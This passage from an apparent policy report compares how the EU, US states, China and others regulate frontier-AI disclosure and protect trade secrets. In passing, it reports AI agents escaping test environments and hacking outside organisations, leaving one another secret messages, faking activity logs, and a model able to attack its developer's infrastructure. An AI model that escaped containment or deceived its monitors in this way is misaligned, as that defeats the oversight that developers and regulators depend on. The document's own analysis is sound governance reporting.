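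Outside experts who evaluate models must also maintain confidentiality and proper security under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. Members of the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, sign confidentiality declarations, according to the Commission.

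Article 78 does not define "strictly necessary", so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether an evaluation needs the model's weights. It also sets no date for deletion. The Commission has five years, and sometimes longer, to impose a fine, which may give it a reason to keep evidence that long. It can also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Article 78 sets no compensation for a leak, although other EU law binds officials to professional secrecy.

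Critics worry instead that companies will use secrecy to obstruct regulators. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that authorities have to prove strict necessity while a company can claim a trade secret with hardly any evidence. He expects companies to redact documents or delay while the two sides argue. He contrasts this with a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring company that would not explain its method. In his account, the court held that a trade secret claim could not justify an automatic refusal, and that an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests.

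The text gives developers a weaker defence than Gauci suggests, though the worry about delay is reasonable. Article 78 restricts what officials may request and how they handle it, but it includes no right to refuse a necessary request because the answer is secret. Article 53 lists trade secrets among the information that authorities will obtain and must keep confidential.

The implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted a year after Gauci wrote, also includes some of the procedure he wanted. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, provide a redacted copy and describe every deletion. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before disclosure, and the Commission must then issue a reasoned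 decision. These rules cover who else may see a document the Commission already has, but not whether the Commission needed it.

A case against a competitor can also expose a developer's documents. If the Commission investigates developer A and the Commission's file contains papers from developer B, A's named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read those papers without redactions, but may not pass them on to A's staff. Any of them who takes a job with A or a competing company within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. The Commission can withhold an especially sensitive document in exceptional circumstances. But under the regulation, a company that volunteers documents agrees to this kind of access, so B should identify its most valuable secrets before it offers to help.

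### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. WSGR says its preferred first step is still an informal "technical compliance dialogue", but it now has formal powers if that fails:

1. **Request information.** It can demand the technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model.** It can test the model itself or appoint outside experts, either because the information it has is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk.
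3. **Require changes.** It can order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a company that answers vaguely to protect a secret risks a fine.

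Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an evaluation may involve much more than a request for documents. It may include access to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Where necessary, the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer does not learn how the Commission tested the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A developer that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply.

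The AI Office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a similar number for staff working on safety. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The right to see everything may be less useful than it appears if the EU lacks the people to read the documents and repeat the tests.

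The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, left the rules for general-purpose models largely unchanged. WSGR says it did not affect the start of enforcement for these models, and the Commission's updated copy of Article 53 marks no changes to the duties there. The law did postpone the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

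### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

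Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the safety questions in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions.

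Most of these questions concern how a company manages risk, and a developer could answer many of them without describing its training methods. Answers about theft are also sensitive for security reasons, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

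Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. In October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Chinese companies' inclusion matters to American and European developers that fear that only they will have to disclose information, because the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

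### The summer's agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google reported a similar incident involving three companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

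*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. By November, according to Uuk, the Office was asking follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. A company can publish a candid account of one incident without giving a regulator the answers to those questions.

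Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents occurred during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test designed for a closed environment becomes a real-world test when the agent gets out. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, gives another argument from people familiar with the Commission's thinking, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks stronger if the company already sold the model in the EU when the test took place, because its Article 55 duties would already have applied.

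The outcome will affect how much developers can keep confidential. If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office may have little right to information about dangerous AI behaviour inside a company before release, when the company's research is most valuable to rivals.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

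## What California, New York, Illinois and Washington require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a disclosure law for frontier models, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. The three state laws require much less technical detail than the EU does, and none requires a developer to hand over its architecture or training methods. They focus on how companies manage extreme risks, and they require each large developer to follow the safety framework it has published. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013 (see "Training-data summaries and the xAI lawsuit over trade secrets").

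### Who California's law covers

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, pre-training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²), or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just under California's threshold. If reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and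 SB 53 applies.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so some duties can begin well before release. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a big group can therefore qualify, while a young company that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not.

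| What SB 53 requires | Who must provide it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic model report | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments in the model report | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
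| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, which may pass them to other parts of government |

### What developers must publish in California

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

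SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, but it does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. That liability gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, because a developer that commits to a specific test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate testing".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

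For each new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card. In the virology example, a large developer would summarise the test and its result and describe the stronger safeguards that its framework called for. It could keep the questions and grading method secret. It could also redact trade secrets under certain conditions (see "Choosing what to publish, summarise, delay or redact").

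A developer does not have to produce a report on a model that only its own staff use. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate or develop the model does not trigger the requirement either, so the developer can bring in testers early without announcing that the model exists.

### What California receives in confidence

A model can do harm before its release, for instance by getting around the developer's monitoring. California's SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

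These summaries could be very useful to a rival because they may show that an unreleased model exists and that the developer's staff already rely on it to do AI research. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but late amendments removed them from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Inside the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

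All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, to deadlines that differ between the states (see "Running one disclosure programme under several countries' laws"). The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
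- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test meant to provoke that behaviour.

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public-records law, so a competitor cannot obtain them through a records request. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The statute does not expressly authorize them to pass on the internal-use summaries.

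From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year. It must leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may still guess which one an incident involves.

A developer may not use a confidentiality agreement, or any other means, to stop employees who work on these risks from reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority. This protection applies if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

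### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. These bans don't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that leaves something out to protect a secret should therefore say so, because an account of a partial test that doesn't mention the gaps could mislead readers.

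The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Late amendments cut it from $10 million. Unlike the EU's fines, the penalty does not rise with a company's turnover, so it is a weak deterrent for the largest developers, even if the state counts several violations. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and report incidents, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

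### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law and most of the same wording. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says it "harmonizes directly with existing rules". Illinois followed with S.B. 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

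Published accounts give different dates for RAISE because New York enacted it and then rewrote it. The first version was to take effect 90 days after it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day but delays some duties for another year.

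| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the Attorney General |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or a reasonable schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or a schedule the office accepts | Quarterly, or a schedule the agency accepts |
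| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual state report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York's differences from California matter most for trade secrets. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while in New York the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A framework vague enough to protect trade secrets and still comply in California might therefore not comply in New York.

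New York's new office can also write rules, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications, including more information after an incident. Developers therefore cannot assume that the current list of requirements is final. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. When it does, it "may consider" trade secrets, whereas California's officials must consider them. Anything the office shares stays exempt from public-records requests.

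The RAISE Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The act directs the office to accept these summaries confidentially, so a court would probably read the exemption to cover them. A careful developer would still mark each summary as a trade secret where it can honestly do so.

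The ownership statement is new in both states. A large developer that is privately held must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. Neither act exempts these statements from public-records requests, as it does some other filings, which may concern a private company whose investors want privacy. A missing statement costs $1,000 a day. Developers also pay a share of each state's costs.

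Illinois adds a yearly independent audit (see "Letting evaluators, auditors and rival developers see confidential material") and requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format. The act delays the safety framework until 2028 but gives no later date for model reports, even though these must summarise risk assessments carried out under that framework. Large developers should plan to publish the reports from January 2027. Most will have a framework by then because California already requires one.

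### What the first year showed

Little of what companies told California in 2026 is public. The state's first annual reports are due in January 2027, along with its first review of whether the thresholds still cover the right companies. In the best-documented test of SB 53 so far, the state decided that the law did not cover the incident.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the law's reporting requirement.

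Three of the four categories plainly did not fit, because nobody had stolen the model's weights, no one was reported hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The category for deceptive models is less clear. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skill. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The state could still conclude that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though reasonable officials could disagree.

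The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit, on terms that excluded some questions about OpenAI's conduct. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

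The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a role, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful. But the statutes cited in the caption of the state's main case against a frontier developer in SB 53's first year are much older and broader. A developer that meets every SB 53 filing duty could therefore face the same kind of suit over a reassuring statement in a blog post.

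### Whether California can check what it is told

The incident supported a criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The paper argued that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also faults the law for creating no dedicated regulator and scattering responsibility among several bodies.

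Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. He then convened the expert group that recommended "trust but verify", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final version required none. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

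Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was never meant to settle how to regulate AI. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a transparency law leaves room for experiment while giving the state the data it needs to respond to new risks, though its value will depend on how well California carries it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, makes the case more fully, arguing that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need to choose well.

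That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence. The most informative incident of 2026 fell outside the reporting duty. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their report is well informed but not detached, since one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

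Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The legislature has since passed SB 813, under which California would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Certified testers could suit a developer with trade secrets better than longer public reports, because the testers could check a claim without publishing the evidence for it.

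### Voluntary agreements with Washington

The federal government already does some confidential testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

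This kind of access can reveal problems that a published report would not. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web and in a user's computer accounts. An attack that combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have succeeded about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI's testers worked on the product itself, and competitors learned about the flaws only when that knowledge was no longer useful.

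Federal law gives decent protection to confidential material that developers share with federal agencies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer should therefore get that promise in writing before it shares a model or a test method.

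But CAISI cannot make a company take part, and a developer that volunteers has no assurance that its rivals will face the same tests. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would change that. It would write CAISI into law, move it out of the standards institute and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI, a legal research group. CAISI would then oversee transparency duties like those in SB 53 and a system of independent auditors. The draft appeared in June 2026 alongside a White House executive order on AI and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Whether a federal law would replace the state ones is a separate dispute (see "Running one disclosure programme under several countries' laws").

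Meanwhile, the White House has obtained commitments directly from developers, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Under a timetable that Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams by 31 December and to hire outside auditors (see "Letting evaluators, auditors and rival developers see confidential material"). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

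An internal safety team costs a developer money but doesn't require it to reveal secrets. The accord appeals to a safety-focused developer because several of its largest rivals accepted the same commitments at the same time. Its weakness is that the commitments are voluntary. A signatory that falls behind on them faces embarrassment and perhaps a dispute with the administration, but not the civil penalties a state can seek.

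### What a company reveals when it sells shares

Securities law can require a company to disclose information about its business that AI laws do not. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its finances, risks and important contracts. The SEC will review a draft in confidence, but the company must publish the draft at least 15 days before presenting the offer to investors. If the final version contains a material falsehood or omission, investors can sue.

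Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and gave its third-quarter results in another filing on 2 November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reported that revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

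The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. No AI disclosure law discussed so far would have required Anthropic to publish that figure. Rivals can learn from it how much computing power the company expects to need, but not how it trains a model, and they would have to find similar sums to act on it.

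Companies must also file copies of certain contracts, including those on which the business substantially depends, which might include a very large computing deal. Under Item 601 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company may redact a term only if it is not material and is of a type that the company treats as private or confidential. The company doesn't need permission first, but it must mark each gap with brackets and state on the first page that it has left information out. SEC staff can ask for the full text and an explanation, and can require the company to file a new version.

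Suppose a developer agrees to buy $50 billion of computing over five years. Investors need the total and probably the conditions under which the supplier can cancel, so the developer would have to disclose those terms. It might be able to withhold the hourly price of one type of chip if that price alone would not affect an investor's decision.

The SEC's test is stricter than the one in the state AI laws, which let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect a trade secret. A company must publish a contract term that is material to investors, even if the term is secret, valuable and damaging to reveal. Private competitors have no such duty, so they can learn about a listed developer's costs without disclosing their own.

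## What China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom require

China makes developers publish much less than the EU or California does, but its officials examine a public AI service more closely before it launches. South Korea has a computation threshold and small fines. Japan and the United Kingdom mostly rely on companies to cooperate.

| | Developers covered | What the government gets | What users or the public get | How secrets are protected |
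|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model | A self-assessment, test questions, data-labelling rules and a test account, with more on request | A short filing entry, a summary of the model, and labels on its output | Officials and assessors must keep commercial secrets |
| **South Korea** | Companies whose AI affects the Korean market, with extra duties for the largest models | Results of safety measures for the largest models | Notice that a service uses AI, and labels on realistic synthetic content | General exemptions for business secrets |
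| **Japan** | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Cooperation when officials ask for it | Nothing specific | The company can decline to share, and general exemptions apply |
| **United Kingdom** | Only developers that agree | Whatever the developer agrees to, which can include unreleased models | Nothing specific | The agreement itself, and general exemptions |

### Filing a public AI service in China

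China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. As translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they cover companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The rules set no FLOP threshold, so they can apply to a small company's chatbot but not to a frontier model used only inside the company that developed it.

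In China, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice the requirement covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. It also covers models that other companies access through an API, and officials may apply it to some products meant only for businesses.

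A company that wants to offer a chatbot in China usually starts with the algorithm filing, which the country introduced in 2022 for systems that recommend content. The company reports its name, the type of service and algorithm, where people will use it, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). It must file within ten working days after launch, and officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this stage was largely a formality.

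The second filing, for large models, is much harder. The company submits:

- a report on its own security assessment
- its agreement with users
- its rules for labelling training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- its set of test questions.

The company also creates test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, so that officials can try the model before the public can. If they don't like its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests, but Bit Wise could not find out to whom.

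Scholars disagreed about whether this filing procedure amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots, though the lawyers interviewed sometimes contradicted one another and said the procedure kept changing. Filing has probably become faster since then. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that the average filing now took two months and that 216 models had completed the procedure in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

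### What China's security assessment asks about data and answers

The assessment follows GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but officials use it to support filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how much a company must be able to document about its training data.

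Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It takes another sample after collection and applies the same limit. The prohibited content includes incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

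The company must also be able to show how it obtained the data. It needs licences for open datasets, contracts and supporting evidence for data it bought, records of data it collected itself, and users' permission to train on what they typed. It may not collect web pages whose owners forbid it in a robots.txt file.

An assessor then checks the records. For data the company collected itself, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for details such as the time and source of collection. The assessor also checks 100 items for material that the owner had said not to collect. People review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

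A companion standard calls for source details, such as web addresses and dataset names, for every sample of training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. A company that followed both standards would have a very detailed record of its training data, which is among the information American developers guard most closely. The company does not submit this record with its filing, but an inspector can ask it to explain the sources and types of its data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works.

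The model's answers must also pass tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, the assessor uses at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Another test uses at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs and ethnicity. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything sensitive.

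None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, so a developer could pass this assessment without running the virology test from the earlier example. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says the standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET also doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow the standards closely. But developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the standard.

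### What the Chinese public sees

After a successful algorithm filing, officials publish an entry and issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app with a link to the entry. Officials announce successful large-model filings separately. The CAC does not publish failed attempts, and a company that doesn't pass can adjust its model and continue.

The security standard requires a company to describe on its website who and what the service is suitable for, its limitations, the personal information it collects and, in summary, the models and algorithms it uses. A company that offers its model through a programming interface must give the same information in its documentation. The standard does not require companies to publish their data sources, test questions or test results.

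China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes two kinds of label. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a notice on an image or a spoken warning in a recording. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A mandatory national standard accompanies the measures, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

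Users can ask for a copy without the explicit label if the service agreement makes their responsibilities clear, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months. Companies also submit material about their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. The labels reveal little about a developer's trade secrets because they show who generated a picture but not how the model works.

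### Why the Chinese system demands so much

Companies take the filing seriously mainly because officials can restrict the public's access to a service. They can delay a launch by asking for more changes, suspend a service, or cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding relevant facts. They can also take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. For a company whose customers are mostly in China, losing access to the public would be far worse than a fine, which the 2022 rules set at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

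The law gives trade secrets some protection. In Toner and colleagues' translation, people who take part in assessments and inspections may not disclose or sell the commercial secrets they learn, and the 2023 measures include a similar duty. Neither text gives a company a procedure for contesting a request, whereas the EU's rules on fines include a procedure for some confidentiality claims.

China's system is still growing. In July 2026 rules on human-like AI services took effect and the CAC announced that seven services running on phones had completed their filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the government was speeding up work on an AI law. The law would require developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with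 a transition period to ease the burden, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Rivals would learn a lot from these disclosures if the law made them public, but little if they went only to regulators.

Some Chinese companies already disclose more about severe risks than the filing asks for. In December 2026, the state-run Global Times reported that DeepSeek had published a policy for managing systemic risk, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax said its new M4 model could escape a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company left some capabilities out of the general release and offered them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. Restricting access in this way can protect the public, and it also keeps the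 capabilities from competitors.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, divides the act into three parts: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI (systems used in critical sectors), safety for frontier models, and broader governance. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of the act, opened its detailed rules for comment in November 2025. It finalised the enforcement decree largely as drafted, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

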